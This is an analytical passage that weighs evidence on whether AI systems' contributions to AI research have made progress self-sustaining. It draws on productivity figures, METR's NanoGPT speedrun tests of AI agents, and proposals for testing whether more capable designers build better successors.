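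On their figures, algorithms that are 10% more efficient raise a model's ECI score by about 0.6 points. If each whole point makes research 15% more productive, 0.6 points add just under 10% to research effort, and with an r of 1 the next round of algorithms is again about 10% better. The threshold for each round of improvement to match the last is therefore 15% per point. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, that upgrade alone would have had to make the company's research 15% more productive.

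The estimate for recent years is lower. Engineers at Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. That comes to about 9% a point, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining itself over this period.

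The conclusion is sensitive to the choice of r, however. This table follows the same 10% improvement around the loop under different assumptions:

| Total productivity gain over 16 points | Next improvement if r = 1 | Next improvement if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Fourfold | 5.5% | 12% |

The fourfold gain passes the threshold if algorithms have been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. The twofold gain, the top of the range technical workers reported in a 2026 survey, fails at either rate. Self-reports are poor evidence here. Even if the engineers are right about their own tasks, total research output would rise by less because it also depends on experiments and computing power.

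An average over 16 points can also hide a trend. If, hypothetically, productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent rate would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the link between capabilities and algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

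Feedback can also speed up progress a great deal without sustaining itself. If each improvement leads to another about 56% as large, as the fourfold gain with an r of 1 implies, the series adds up to about 2.3 times the original improvement. Progress would eventually run at more than twice the speed that human effort alone could support, but would still slow down if companies stopped adding people and computers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Rapid progress can occur while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices progress speeding up. The pace of new releases is therefore a bad guide to whether an explosion has begun.

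A self-sustaining acceleration also would not have to improve everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities will probably accelerate first, because machines can easily check whether an algorithm runs faster. In Chalmers's terms, a gap between narrow and broad progress would be a correlation obstacle.

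The acceleration could also be brief. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them, even an infinite improvement only halves the total computation. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A few months of dramatic progress would be hard to tell apart from the first months of an explosion.

### What AI systems have contributed to AI research

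More direct evidence comes from tests in which machines do research. METR ran such a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements by the contestants had made training 33 times as fast. To estimate the work involved, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model for an estimate. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Much of that time went into ideas that failed. At this rate, the 33-fold speedup would have taken about 5,600 hours and cost nearly $900,000, though METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

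METR then gave six AI models the same task, starting from the 78th record, with a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents found some improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars, while further spending on people kept producing results.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. It quickly picks the fruit it can reach, and after that, more robot time achieves very little. In this analogy, further progress depends on how high the next robot can reach. If each new model reaches a little higher, progress may resume with every release, and testing only one generation of models would not predict this.

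The test was also hard for the agents in one respect, because people had already found most of the easy improvements by the 78th record. An agent that started from the first version would presumably have found many more improvements, but many of them would have repeated what people already knew.

The companies' own figures are more impressive and harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing all their own code to taking short snippets from chatbots, and then to using agents that can write entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a long program may not be useful and good ideas can reduce the amount of code.

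Anthropic also compared its models' choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This is closer to what Chalmers needs, because deciding what to try next is a large part of designing a successor. But beating a person in 64% of decisions does not imply any particular gain in the next model. The advantage could add almost nothing if most of the decisions matter little, or a great deal if one of them starts a new line of research.

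Spending figures are even weaker evidence. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on such agents rises from close to zero in February to about $600 by late August. He guesses that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The company evidently thinks the agents are worth paying for, but spending is an input to research and doesn't measure progress. If progress did not speed up to match, a 100-fold increase would be a sign of diminishing returns.

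None of these figures measures how much of the research machines could do alone, and even complete automation would not by itself be an intelligence explosion. If a company replaced 1,000 researchers with machines that did the same work at the same pace, AI would do all the work on its next model, but the model would arrive no sooner.

### The effect of a more intelligent designer

The estimate closest to Chalmers's question comes from a brief remark by Cunningham and colleagues about how many extra copies of an AI researcher would be worth as much as a more capable version. Older estimates of how developers can trade training computation against running costs imply that one more ECI point is worth about 16% to 35% more copies.

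This gives another way to check whether the feedback sustains itself. Research effort rises by 15% a point only if running AI researchers takes up a large enough share of a company's research budget. That share would have to be about half with the higher estimate, and even the entire budget would not quite be enough with the lower one. Companies do not publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. However, the estimates come from 2023 and combine studies of different tasks, none of which was to design an AI system. A cleverer model might be worth only 35% more copies at answering questions but thousands more copies at inventing a new architecture.

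In ordinary development, nobody can observe the effect of the designer's intelligence on its own. When a company's newest model helps to build the next one, the company usually also has more chips, more data, more staff and the lessons of its last attempt. If the successor is much better, any of these could be the reason. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to researchers' productivity. Such a trial would remove most of the confounding, but it would still measure the productivity of a team of people and AI, not the intelligence of the system the team builds.

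To test the proportionality thesis, researchers would have to give several AI designers of different ability the same computers, data, tools and time, and let each build a successor. They would then have to compare the successors' ability as designers by letting them build successors of their own. The NanoGPT test included the first part of this process, since six models started from the same program with the same spending limit. But they were competing to speed up the training of a small language model, which cannot design anything.
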